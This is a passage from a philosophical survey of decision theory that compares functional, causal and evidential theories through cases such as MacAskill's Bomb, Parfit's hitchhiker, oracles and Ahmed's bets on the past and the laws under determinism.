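where V(o, π) is the expected utility of following π after observing o. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The four policies are then worth the following:

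| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

The best policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. The predictor considered only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the thousand behind when the box is empty.

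Suppose that dying is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000, and that the driver is right 99 per cent of the time. A policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990, while a policy of not paying has one of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.

An agent who updates first begins from what she has observed. If she sees a full box, she discards every possibility in which it is empty and compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. She ignores the probability of seeing a full box, which was 0.99 under some policies and 0.01 under others.

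The two methods agree if her policy doesn't affect what she observes, and if what she gets after one observation doesn't depend on what she would have done after another. The sum then has a separate term for each observation, and she maximizes it by choosing the best act for each. Most ordinary decisions meet both conditions.

It also answers an objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Demski had told MacAskill that FDT is supposed to do well by expected utility calculated from the prior, meaning the credences at the start of the problem. MacAskill replies with a choice between two sandwiches. His prior was that he preferred avocado to hummus, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He should obviously choose hummus, but he thinks the prior favours avocado.

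By his prior credences, avocado is the better choice if he has to name one sandwich for all circumstances. Suppose his prior probability of preferring avocado was 0.7, and the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 to him and the other 6. Always choosing avocado is then worth 8.8 and always choosing hummus 7.2, but choosing whichever he turns out to prefer is worth 10. Under this best policy, he chooses hummus once he knows he prefers it. So a person can judge policies by old credences without ignoring what she has learned since.

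The methods can also disagree when the agent has no influence on what she observes. Vaniver, commenting on MacAskill's essay, describes a predictor who offers the agent a bet on a fair coin. She wins $2 if she calls it correctly and loses $1 if she doesn't. Either side can refuse to pay, and the predictor pays only if the prediction is that the agent would have paid if she had lost. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the agent has lost, paying costs her $1 and gains her nothing. Under CDT and EDT she refuses, so the predictor will never pay her when she wins.

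### Bomb

In MacAskill's own, much harsher test case, the last man in the universe must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. If he takes Left and there is a bomb in it, he will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs him $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated him to find out which box he would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that he would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left.

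The note might affect what he does, so the case must specify whether the predictor took it into account. If she considered only what he would do without a note, his best policy is to take Left unless a note tells him there is a bomb in it. He would then almost always save the $100 and, provided a note always accompanied the bomb, he would never burn. Under FDT, he would therefore take Right on reading the note. MacAskill's result follows if the predictor instead considered what he would do on learning that the bomb is in Left, and put it there if and only if she expected him to take Right.

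Let D be the loss in dollars that he would find as bad as burning to death. Before he reads anything, the expected losses are

```
take Left on learning of the bomb:  D / 10^24
take Right on learning of the bomb: 100
```

The policy of taking Left is therefore better if D is less than 10^26 dollars, which is roughly a trillion times what the world produces in a year. But once he has read the note, taking Left means certain death and taking Right costs $100. Under CDT and EDT he takes Right, while under FDT he takes Left unless D is above that threshold.

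FDT gives this advice only if he trusts the predictor extraordinarily well. Suppose D is $10 million. If there is more than one chance in 100,000 that the bomb would be there even though he would take Left, he should take Right under FDT too. In real life, anyone would doubt such a predictor more than that. MacAskill can exclude these doubts by stipulation, but they may still affect our reaction to the story.

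Horror at burning to death may also affect how people judge the choice. One of MacAskill's readers imagines a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning its user to death. The reader thinks most people wouldn't press it, though they run greater risks for less every day. The reader suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a policy of taking Left then costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right costs about $100. With the fine, taking Left after reading the note seems less shocking, but it still means losing $1,000 when one could have lost $100.

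MacAskill generalizes from the case to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of how much utility each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this. Some may object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He replies that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

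Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying Parfit's driver, taking one box when the million is visible, and refusing the perfect blackmailer who has already written. Anyone who accepts FDT's recommendations in those cases already rejects the principle, so the principle by itself won't persuade a defender of FDT. The bomb case is more persuasive, because someone who is happy to pay the driver may find it much harder to take the box with the bomb.

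### The appeal to prior expectation

In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn accepts that the man should take Left and says that people who would do so almost never face a bomb. Heighn quotes Vaniver, who compares the man to passengers who died in a plane crash. Vaniver argues that it would be silly to call them fools for boarding, since we should judge their choice by what they knew at the time. Demski likewise compares the man to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational.

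These comparisons support the policy but not the act. The passengers didn't know that their plane would crash, and the gambler can't withdraw his bet. The man with the note is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that his plane will crash, when he can still change his ticket for $100. If we judge choices by what people know when they make them, we should judge his choice of box by what he knows after reading the note.

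Demski has a better argument. The predictor in the story hardly ever errs, so the story describes many possible outcomes besides the one the man faces. Demski thinks that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do in the whole arrangement. By that standard, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better.

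A critic can respond by comparing only people who face the same decision, as Schwarz did about blackmail. Among those who have read the note, people who take Right lose $100, while people who take Left burn to death.

### Whether the situation is real

Some defenders deny that the man knows he will burn if he takes Left. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* points out that the predictor simulated him, and that the simulation saw whatever he sees. He therefore can't tell whether he is the real man or the simulation, so MacAskill is wrong to say that he takes Left "in the full knowledge" that he will burn. If he is the simulation, taking Left causes the predictor to leave the real box empty.

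The essay compares this to waking in one of two identical rooms after someone has tossed a coin. A box in front of you contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You should take the box, because it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what you should do if the coin landed tails would be pointless, since you can't tell whether it did.

This reply depends on how the predictor works. She might have predicted the man's choice by examining his brain, without creating anyone who could wonder whether he was real. FDT would still recommend Left in that case, so doubts about being simulated can't be the general reason for its advice, even if they would give him a reason to take Left in MacAskill's version.

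They give him a reason there only under further conditions. The simulation has to see a bomb, because otherwise he could infer from seeing one that he is real. He also has to care about the real man. If he cares only about himself, and the simulation ends as soon as it has chosen, then taking Left gains him nothing if he is the simulation and burns him if he is the real man. Even if he does care about the real man, causal reasoning favours Left only if he already expects to take it, as with Ruth and her simulated double.

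A commenter on Heighn's essay goes further, arguing that a policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation, including ones that never occur, and that her choice of policy helps determine which ones occur. On this view, a thought experiment can describe someone seeing a bomb without implying that anybody ever sees one. Another reader objects that whatever is happening to an agent must be real.

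The first commenter is right about policies considered from outside, since we can say what we would do if the sky turned green even though it never will. But a man reading the note can't conclude that his situation never occurs. At most he can conclude that it is occurring in a simulation, a possibility the previous reply already relied on.

### Success, commitment and the best act

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that its followers get more of what they want. Greene tries to make this kind of argument precise by treating it as an experiment. An experimenter varies one thing, controls for whatever that thing doesn't affect, and measures the result. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what she varies and what she controls for:

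| What she varies | What she controls for | Best choice with an opaque box | Best choice with a transparent box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| The act | Everything about which the act is no evidence | One box | Both boxes |
| The agent's decision theory | Everything the theory doesn't cause | One box | One box |

Which choice is more successful therefore depends on which experiment we mean. Greene is most interested in the last one and calls theories that do well in it "success-first". The case for this approach is that among people with the same goals, abilities and luck, and with accurate beliefs, the most rational should tend to do best, because it is odd to think of rationality as a handicap. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Greene sets aside problems that reward or punish people for the theory they hold.

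This standard supports taking one box in the transparent problem only if the agent's theory can causally influence the prediction. Greene notes that if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the agent's theory has no effect on it. One could still study what happens when someone designs different kinds of agents, but Greene treats that as a separate question from how the agents should choose. In MacAskill's story, the predictor died long ago. If she made her forecast before the man had any theory of choice, adopting one that recommends Left could not have kept the bomb out of the box. Greene's experiment would then count against taking Left. FDT's defenders need a comparison in which the output of the man's procedure differs for the predictor too, so they must assume the kind of dependence that causalists reject.

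MacAskill's further doubt about arguments from success is that the best theory to follow depends on what the world is like and on who is asking. If he could see into the opaque boxes and his daughter couldn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, because he would know that the contents were fixed. He also thinks the best procedure for a real person would be mostly rough rules, since nobody can constantly calculate expected utilities.

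Several philosophers have appealed to commitment instead. Greene discusses three versions:

- David Gauthier holds roughly that if following a plan would have had the highest expected utility at an earlier time, the agent should carry it out now. Greene objects that he doesn't say which earlier time counts. In Newcomb's problem, a time before the prediction favours one box and a time after it favours both.
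- Edward McClennen ties the plan to a resolution the agent actually made. This settles the time, but it doesn't help someone who first hears about the predictor when the boxes are in front of her.
- Christopher Meacham says that an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act, judging by the credences she would have had before acquiring any evidence. She needn't have foreseen the problem. But if binding works causally, its value depends on whether she would be binding herself before or after the prediction, and it is hard to say what someone with no evidence should believe about that. Greene calculates that with a nearly perfect predictor she should take both boxes if her probability of being early enough is below 0.001.

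Greene suggests that FDT may avoid Meacham's difficulty because it is based on what depends on the agent's procedure, not on when she could have bound herself. This requires counterfactuals about the procedure's output, which have their own difficulties.

One can also read FDT as advice about commitment and leave the question of which acts are rational to another theory. On this reading, an agent should resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance, even in situations she hasn't thought of. This resolution would help her with Parfit's driver and with future blackmailers. It would also lead her to take Left in Bomb, if she could keep to it when she saw the bomb.

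This makes FDT's advice easier to understand, because people do sometimes carry out a resolution after the reason for making it has gone. It also leaves a causalist with little to dispute, since she already recommends binding oneself before a prediction. FDT's advice goes further than hers only when the prediction came before the resolution, as in Bomb. Two readers of MacAskill's essay, discussing a man who cares only about himself, agree that before opening his eyes he would want to bind himself to take Left, and that if he has failed to do so, it is rational for him to take Right.

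MacAskill suggests assessing acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own expected effects, a view he calls global CDT. On this view, it can be right to become someone who pays the driver even though paying him is the wrong act. Demski objects that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should lead to the best acts. A person who endorses her character but condemns what it makes her do seems to be in conflict with herself. He adds that followers of CDT and EDT would often choose FDT for their future selves, whereas followers of FDT would keep it.

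Demski's complaint does make global CDT look less tidy, but the division may simply come from the facts. Being a certain kind of person has effects that a single act lacks, because others can respond to the kind of person someone is before that person acts. A man who has read the predictor's note and asks what to do is asking about his act, and if he wants to avoid burning, he has every reason to pay the $100. Demski's standard is more useful to someone designing an agent, or making a resolution, before any predictor has looked.

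### Knowing what lies downstream

In all these cases the agent knows a fact that her act can't affect. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow considers agents whose knowledge of future facts was caused by those facts. Knowing that it will snow next winter doesn't count, since next winter's snow didn't cause the belief. Gallow supposes that an oracle, who might be a time traveller or have a crystal ball, sees the future much as other people see the present.

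You can know a fact about the future that your choice doesn't influence. Suppose that for $50 you can buy a bet that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle says it will land tails. You should decline. But a version of CDT that uses only the coin's objective chances values the bet at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, whatever the oracle says. Gallow proposes holding fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence, even if it lies in the future. Buying the bet doesn't influence the coin, so tails is held fixed and the bet is worth −$50.

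The harder cases concern outcomes that the agent does influence. A pauper must fight tomorrow. His chance of surviving is 90 per cent if he spends his savings on armour and 10 per cent if he doesn't. The oracle tells him he will survive. Surviving with his savings is worth 11 to him, surviving without them 10, dying with them 1 and dying without them 0. Under EDT he takes his survival as given and keeps his money, since 11 is more than 10.

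Gallow thinks this reasoning confuses two claims. The pauper knows that he will survive, but he doesn't know that he would survive whatever he did. If he is going to buy the armour, it will probably save his life, and going without it would be worth only 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If he isn't going to buy it, he will survive anyway, and buying it would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 compared with the 11 he will get. Let b be his credence that he will buy it. Under CDT,

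```
U(buy)       = 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b
U(don't buy) = 2b + 11(1 − b) = 11 − 9b
```

He should buy the armour if b is more than one fifth. Whatever he expects to do will then seem to have been the right choice, unless he is quite unsure what he will do.

In another of Gallow's cases, under CDT, the option the agent expects to take looks worse than the alternative. She must flip either a black coin or a white one. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin usually lands tails and carries no bet. An oracle says that the coin she flips will land tails. Under EDT, she flips the white coin. Under CDT, if she is nearly sure she will flip the white coin, the black one looks better, because the oracle's report was about the white coin and gives her no information about how the black one would have landed. If she expects to flip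 the black coin, the white one looks better. The two options have equal expected value under CDT when her credence that she will flip the black coin is one quarter.

Gallow considers it a fault in CDT that its advice depends on what the agent expects to do, but not a new one, since Death in Damascus had already exposed it. He thinks CDT values the acts correctly in each case, given what the agent is going to do. Someone watching a friend buy the armour could truthfully say that it probably saved his life.

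Evaluating policies gives a firmer answer for the pauper. Before he hears the oracle, always buying armour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and never buying it is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. An agent who compared these two policies would therefore buy armour even after hearing the oracle predict survival, and would likewise take one box while looking at the million. But the story doesn't give probabilities for policies that depend on the oracle's report. If the pauper would buy armour only on hearing that he will die, the report and the outcome would depend on each other.

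### Smoking after a medical report

Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, disagrees with Gallow about a similar case. In Stern's case, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs. You would enjoy smoking, and an oracle shows you the result of a future medical test, which indicates that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you may as well smoke, since your lungs will blacken "no matter what you do".

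Gallow replies, as he did about the pauper, that you know your lungs will blacken but not that they would blacken if you refrained. If hardly anything except smoking blackens lungs, the report is mainly evidence that you are going to smoke. If you then find yourself refraining, you have evidence that the report was wrong or that you misremember it, so you shouldn't treat the report as settled while you deliberate. Stern doesn't say what else might blacken your lungs. If a rare gene could also do it, Gallow thinks CDT's advice again depends on what you expect to do.

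Gallow's point is clearest when the oracle reports the choice itself. You can take $1 or $100, and she tells you that you will take the $1. You should still take the $100. If you take the $1, you may have known that you would, but you would not have known this if you had taken the $100.

### Updating first or supposing first

When a known fact is downstream of the act, the order in which the agent updates and supposes also matters. In another of Gallow's cases, Santa has left two gifts, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. You have a sticker to put on either gift, and your choice doesn't affect who gets what. The oracle says that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy. Her report rules out two of the four equally likely combinations of toy and sticker.

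- If you update first, it is equally likely that the toy is in your gift or in your sister's. Supposing that you put the sticker on your own gift doesn't move the toy, so your chance of getting it remains one half.
- If you suppose first that the sticker is on your own gift, the toy is still equally likely to be in either. When you then add the oracle's report, it must be in yours.

In Gallow's version of CDT, you update first and are indifferent about the sticker. Christopher Hitchcock proposed the other order, under which you should put the sticker on your own gift, as EDT also recommends. Gallow objects that your sister might then pay $90 to put the sticker on hers, even though anyone who could see inside the gifts would know that she was wasting her money. This won't persuade an evidentialist, since a causalist can make the same objection to taking one box.

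Stern explains why cutting the arrows into an act doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Fiona has food poisoning after eating lunch and dinner at unconnected restaurants. Learning that her lunch was safe makes her suspect the dinner, because two independent causes become correlated once one knows their common effect. Cutting the arrows into an act removes correlations that come from its causes, but not those that come from knowing its effects.

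Stern uses a case by Nevin Climenhaga to show how supposing an act before taking account of known facts can mislead a causalist. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down the door if he has to. Your crystal ball shows your own door lying on the ground tomorrow morning. If you don't kick it down, the burglar almost certainly did. If you do, the chance that he picked your house is only one in 1,000. If you suppose the kick first and then take account of the fallen door, you will hurt your foot kicking it down to make a burglary less likely. But kicking the door has no effect on the burglar, so a causalist should say that you have no reason to do it. Stern takes no position on whether causalists are right about that, since his aim is to state their theory correctly.

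His solution is to treat the fallen door as the result of an intervention too. The agent updates as if something independent of both her and the burglar had set the door to "down". This cuts the arrows into the door, so kicking it is no longer evidence about the burglary.

But it also stops the door from being evidence of burglary, so her credence that the burglar has picked her house stays at one in 1,000. Suppose she could also pay $50 to store $10,000 of valuables with a neighbour. If she considers only the storage, her options don't affect the door, so she updates in the ordinary way and pays. If she considers kicking and storage together, Stern's rule seems to imply that storage would save her only $10 on average, so she keeps her valuables at home. It is hard to see why considering the kick should change her decision about storage. Updating first avoids this problem. If she has no thought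 of kicking the door, she becomes almost certain that the burglar will break it down. Under CDT she holds that credence fixed when she compares her options, so she leaves the door alone and pays for the storage.

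## Choices settled by earlier facts and laws

In a deterministic world, an agent can't fully obey CDT's rule to hold fixed every fact her act doesn't affect. Determinism is the view that the complete state of the world at any time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything at every other time. Suppose it is true, and Ruth is going to cook tonight. Yesterday's state and the laws then entail that she cooks. To suppose that she doesn't, she must suppose either that yesterday was different or that something breaks a law. But her act affects neither yesterday's state, which is upstream of it, nor the laws, which are neither upstream nor downstream.

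In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces the difficulty to a fact about logic. An agent may control what she does even when it is entailed by several facts together, none of which she controls.

The formula for CDT fails for the same reason. K has to include both yesterday's state and the laws, so in a deterministic world each K determines what Ruth does. If K entails that she cooks, the probability of a good supper given K and not cooking is undefined.

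This makes no practical difference in most choices. Perhaps Ruth would have stayed out of the kitchen if a few particles had been elsewhere yesterday, or if a law had failed for an instant in her brain. She doesn't care about either, so she gets the same advice whichever she supposes. The conflict matters only when something she values depends on the exact past or on the laws.

### Two conditionals

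Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, states the conflict using two counterfactuals about an agent in a deterministic world:

- If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been broken.
- If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.

If the laws of nature and the initial conditions determine all of history, they determine what you choose. Holding fixed whatever your choice doesn't influence, it seems true that the laws would have been the same if you had chosen differently, and also that the initial conditions would have been the same. Standard theories can't accept both conditionals, because they follow Lewis in judging counterfactuals by the nearest possible worlds. If both were true, the nearest worlds where you choose differently would have the actual laws and initial conditions. You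 would therefore make your actual choice in those worlds, which is a contradiction.

Lewis rejected the first conditional because, in the worlds he counted as nearest, a small miracle (an event that breaks one of the actual laws) occurs shortly before the choice. Cian Dorr rejects the second because, in the worlds he counts as nearest, the actual laws always hold and the past differs slightly all the way back to the beginning.

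### Betting on the past and on the laws

Arif Ahmed designed bets that turn this conflict into an objection to CDT. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie believes that she is free to take either bet and that the past nevertheless determines which one she takes. So she is certain that P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 is sure to lose her $1 and Bet 2 is sure to win her $1, and under EDT she takes Bet 2. Under CDT with a fixed past, she uses a single credence p in P:

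```
U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p)  = 11p − 1
U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p)  = 11p − 10
```

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever p is, so she takes the bet that she is sure to lose. She could win the $10 only by taking Bet 1 when yesterday's state led to Bet 2. That would require a miracle, and she is certain that there are none.

Schwarz shares Ahmed's judgment about a similar bet on the laws but not about this one, and thinks the wording influences readers. If the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, then she takes Bet 2, so it isn't clear that P is beyond her influence. Kment's version of P avoids this problem without changing the calculation. In his version, P is the claim that yesterday's state, combined with the laws of the actual world, necessitates her taking Bet 2. This claim is only about yesterday, since in a world with other laws, yesterday's state could be of this kind and Suzie could still take Bet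 1.

A causalist could instead let the past vary and hold the laws fixed, as Dorr's reading does. P would be false if Suzie took Bet 1 and true if she took Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. But Kment constructs a matching bet on the laws. Let S be the state the world was actually in yesterday, and let Q be the proposition that the laws are such that S leads to Bet 2. The payoffs are the same, with Q in place of P. Suzie is again certain that Q is true if and only if she takes Bet 2. If she holds the laws fixed, she treats Q as equally probable whichever bet she takes, so Bet 1 again looks $9 better and again loses.

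Ahmed's own bet on the laws, as Kment presents it, concerns speaking the truth. Suzie is confident of a deterministic theory L, and she must either assert it or deny it. Speaking truly is worth 1 to her and speaking falsely 0. As an example, let her credence in L be 0.9 whichever she does, and let t be her credence that she will assert it. If she holds the past fixed, there are three possibilities:

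- L is true and she is going to assert it. Asserting it is worth 1. Denying it would take a miracle, which would make L false, so denying it would be worth 1 too.
- L is true and she is going to deny it. Asserting it would take a miracle and make L false, so both acts are worth 0.
- L is false, and would be false whatever she said. Asserting it is worth 0 and denying it is worth 1.

```
U(assert L) = 0.9t
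U(deny L)   = 0.9t + 0.1
```

She should therefore deny a theory that she thinks is 90 per cent likely to be true.

James Joyce defends CDT by questioning whether these are real decisions. If the laws are deterministic, one of the two options is impossible for the agent, so he thinks she should compare them only on the assumption that the laws aren't deterministic. Kment responds with a bet on determinism itself, offered to someone who is nearly certain that determinism is true:

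| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | wins $1,000,000 | wins nothing |
| Bet against it | loses $1,000,000 | wins $1 |

By Joyce's reasoning, the agent should ignore the first column and bet against determinism to win $1, although she is nearly certain that this will cost her $1 million. This is a good reason to reject Joyce's defence, whether or not a determined choice is a real choice.

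### Keeping both conditionals

Gallow accepts both conditionals and denies that we can combine them. On his theory, a counterfactual is true if an intervention on its first part yields its second part in some correct causal model. For a bet on whether there is a miracle, the model is

```
your choice          → winnings
whether a law breaks → winnings
```

No miracle occurs in the actual world, and setting your choice doesn't change that, so the first conditional is true. A second model replaces the miracle with the initial conditions, and it makes the second conditional true.

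One can't merge the two models, because Gallow requires that a model's variables be able to take every combination of values. You can't choose differently if the initial conditions are the actual ones and no miracle occurs, so no correct model contains variables for the choice, the initial conditions and whether a miracle occurs. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether this sentence is true: "If you had chosen differently, either a law would have been broken or the initial conditions would have been different."

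Gallow also has to show that graphs with no arrow from the choice to the laws are correct. For each act, he considers the possible worlds not too different from ours in which you perform it. Your choice influences whether a miracle occurs only if the occurrence of a miracle varies with your choice in a regular way across these worlds.

Suppose the nearby worlds are like Lewis's, with the actual past and small miracles. Among the worlds where you choose as you actually do, the actual world contains no miracle but the others do, so your choice doesn't determine whether a miracle occurs. If the nearby worlds are like Dorr's, none contains a miracle whatever you choose, so your choice again makes no difference to whether one occurs. A parallel argument shows that your choice doesn't influence whether the universe began in precisely the state it did.

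The argument depends on considering nearby worlds other than the actual one, even for the act you actually perform. But on many theories of counterfactuals, the actual world is the only one to consider when a supposition is true. Gallow objects that, by this rule, the birth of Jesus determined the Defenestration of Prague in 1618, although a slight difference in how he was born could have changed the course of European history.

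Gallow tests his theory on bets adapted from Ahmed's. You are certain there are no miracles. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one, and Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. On Lewis's reading, if you take A and get $10, B would have paid $11, and if you take B and get $1, A would have paid nothing. B therefore looks $1 better either way, although you know A will pay $9 more. On Gallow's reading, there would be no miracle whichever bet you took, so you take A. His theory also gives the right answer if the bets are about whether the initial conditions were c, an exact state you are certain was actual.

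But the theory gives no advice if the bets are on the claim that the initial conditions were c and there are no miracles. Gallow doesn't count this as a failure, because he is unsure whether the combination is outside your control. Two facts can each be outside your control even though their combination isn't. If you don't toss a coin, for example, it doesn't land heads and it doesn't land tails. You couldn't have made sure that it landed heads, or made sure that it landed tails, but you could have made sure that it landed one way or the other by tossing it. Still, you are certain of the whole claim as well as of its parts, and it is strange that CDT tells you to take a sure $10 over a sure $1 when the bet is on either part, but gives no advice when it is on both.

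The theory also seems to do less well with Ahmed's original bet. The state c is one exact state, but P is true of every state that leads to Bet 2. If the nearby worlds are like Lewis's, Suzie's choice has no influence on P, so under CDT she still takes Bet 1 and loses. If they are like Dorr's, P is true in all the nearby worlds where she takes Bet 2 and false in all those where she takes Bet 1. She would then take the winning bet, but only because, by Gallow's test, her choice would influence what kind of state the world was in yesterday.

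### A dilemma about laws and boxes

Adam Elga argues in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that causalists want to hold two views that they can't hold together. The first is that if you care only about speaking the truth, and are confident of a deterministic theory, you must say "yes" when someone asks whether it is true. The second is that you must take two boxes when doing so causally dominates taking one.

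*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) presents its argument through two problems that offer the same two acts, raising your hand and keeping it down. D is a deterministic theory you are confident in. H is the proposition that the initial conditions were of a kind that, under D, leads to your raising your hand. The prize m can be read as a million dollars, t as a thousand, and k as any prize.

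| Problem 1 | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | k | 0 |
| Keep it down | 0 | k |

| Problem 2 | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | m | 0 |
| Keep it down | m + t | t |

In Problem 1, it seems you should raise your hand, since you are confident of D. Problem 2 is a Newcomb problem in which the initial conditions replace the prediction. Keeping your hand down is better by t whether or not H is true, so a causalist will keep it down however small t is.

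Let Pr_R be the probabilities you use when you suppose that you raise your hand, and Pr_N those you use when you suppose that you don't. Elga doesn't say how you should arrive at them. He assumes only that they give no probability to impossible combinations, such as D and H both being true while you keep your hand down. One can then state the core of his argument in a line:

```
Pr_R(H) ≥ Pr_R(D) > Pr_N(not-D) ≥ Pr_N(H)
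```

The first step holds because, when you raise your hand, D can be true only if H is true too. The second must hold for raising your hand to be better in Problem 1. The third holds because, when you keep your hand down, H can be true only if D is false. So H is more probable on the supposition that you raise your hand, and if t is small enough compared with m, you should raise it in Problem 2 as well. The causalist therefore can't get both answers from a single way of supposing the acts.

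CDT's rule of leaving credences in unaffected facts unchanged would give both answers, but it conflicts with Elga's assumption. Say your credence is 0.9 in D and 0.5 in H. If both stay the same when you suppose that you raise your hand, then the probability that D is true and H is false must be at least 0.4. But if you raise your hand, D can't be true while H is false.

Some causalists accept that result. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Timothy Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, proposes adding impossible worlds to the standard theory of counterfactuals. You could then suppose a world with the actual past and the actual laws in which you act differently, just as FDT has an agent suppose that a function returns something it doesn't. This follows the instruction to hold everything fixed, but the supposition can't be true. Kment points out that this alone doesn't help Suzie. P is still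 equally probable whichever bet she takes, so she still prefers Bet 1, hoping for $10 that she could win only in an impossible world.

### Credences that shift during deliberation

Fusco accepts Elga's proof that no single set of credences supports both answers, but denies that it refutes CDT. An agent might begin both problems with the same credences but have different credences in each by the time she acts, because the prizes affect what she expects to do, which in turn affects her credences about the past.

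In Fusco's example, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the woman to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected her to go. The woman starts out 75 per cent sure that the predictor expected her to stay. Under CDT, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, so she decides to stay. Her credence that the money is in Hoboken then rises towards 1.

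In a second problem, she starts with the same credences. A predictor has put $20 in her bank account if the prediction was that she would stay, and $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus whatever the prediction was. Going leaves her $5 better off either way, so she goes. As she does so, her credence that the predictor expected her to stay falls towards 0.

Fusco thinks the same can happen in Elga's problems. Your confidence that you will raise your hand and your confidence in H rise together in Problem 1 and fall together in Problem 2. If you faced both problems at once, as an objector might suggest, their payoffs would add up to a third problem, in which keeping your hand down no longer dominates unless t is greater than k. A causalist can raise her hand in that problem without giving up any of her commitments.

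The reply to the simultaneous case succeeds, but the New Jersey example differs importantly from Problem 1. The woman's prizes depend only on the prediction, whereas in Problem 1 your prize depends on whether D is true. Suppose you have become certain that you will raise your hand and are still 90 per cent sure of D. You are then at least 90 per cent sure of H. Now suppose that you keep your hand down, holding H fixed because it is about the past. On this supposition, D has to be false wherever H is true, so D is false with probability at least 0.9. Keeping your hand down therefore looks at least as good as raising it.

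The same is true whatever you expect to do. If you hold H fixed, Pr_R(D) can't be greater than Pr(H), and Pr_N(not-D) can't be less than Pr(H). Shifting credences can therefore make raising your hand the better act in Problem 1 only if H may vary with the act, but the argument for keeping it down in Problem 2 requires that H not vary. Fusco says the approach doesn't have to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. That seems right about New Jersey, where the agent's winnings don't depend on the answer, but in Problem 1 they do.

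### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment's rule of evaluating an act at worlds that match the actual one in every unaffected fact needs an amendment in a deterministic world, because those facts may rule the act out, and then there are no such worlds. Lewis would then turn to the worlds that match most closely. Kment thinks this is a mistake, because the agent would be considering worlds that she knows to be wrong about facts she can't affect. She should instead evaluate the act on the assumption that it is compatible with the unaffected facts:

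```
U(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | K is compatible with A) × V(A, K)
```

V(A, K) is the value of the outcome that A and K together entail. Kment considers only cases where they do entail one.

He supports the formula by imagining an adviser who has the agent's options and values but knows all the unaffected facts. The agent can reasonably defer to such an adviser. The adviser values an act by the outcome it would have if the facts allow it, and has nothing to evaluate if they rule it out. The agent doesn't know the facts, so she uses her best estimate of the adviser's valuation, on the assumption that there is one.

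The formula agrees with CDT in some cases and with EDT in others. If the agent is certain that every K leaves both acts open, she learns nothing from the assumption, and the weights are her ordinary credences Pr(K), as in CDT. If she is certain that K settles what she does, K is compatible with A only if she will do A, so the weights are Pr(K | A), as in EDT. If she is unsure whether the facts settle her act, the value is a weighted average of the two.

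Suzie is certain that the facts settle her act. Bet 1 is compatible only with facts that lead to it, and P is false in all of them, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 is worth $1, so she takes it. The corresponding bet on the laws has the same result.

Sandgren and Williamson proposed another way to get Suzie's bet right, which is for an agent to ignore any outcome that she is certain, given the act, would break the laws. Kment replies with a case in which a coin tossed yesterday had a 60 per cent chance of landing tails. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Suzie could win or lose either bet, so there is no outcome to ignore, and the proposal gives the same result as ordinary CDT, that Bet 1 is better. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has probability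 0.4. If she takes Bet 2, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, which has probability 0.6. Kment's formula gives these values.

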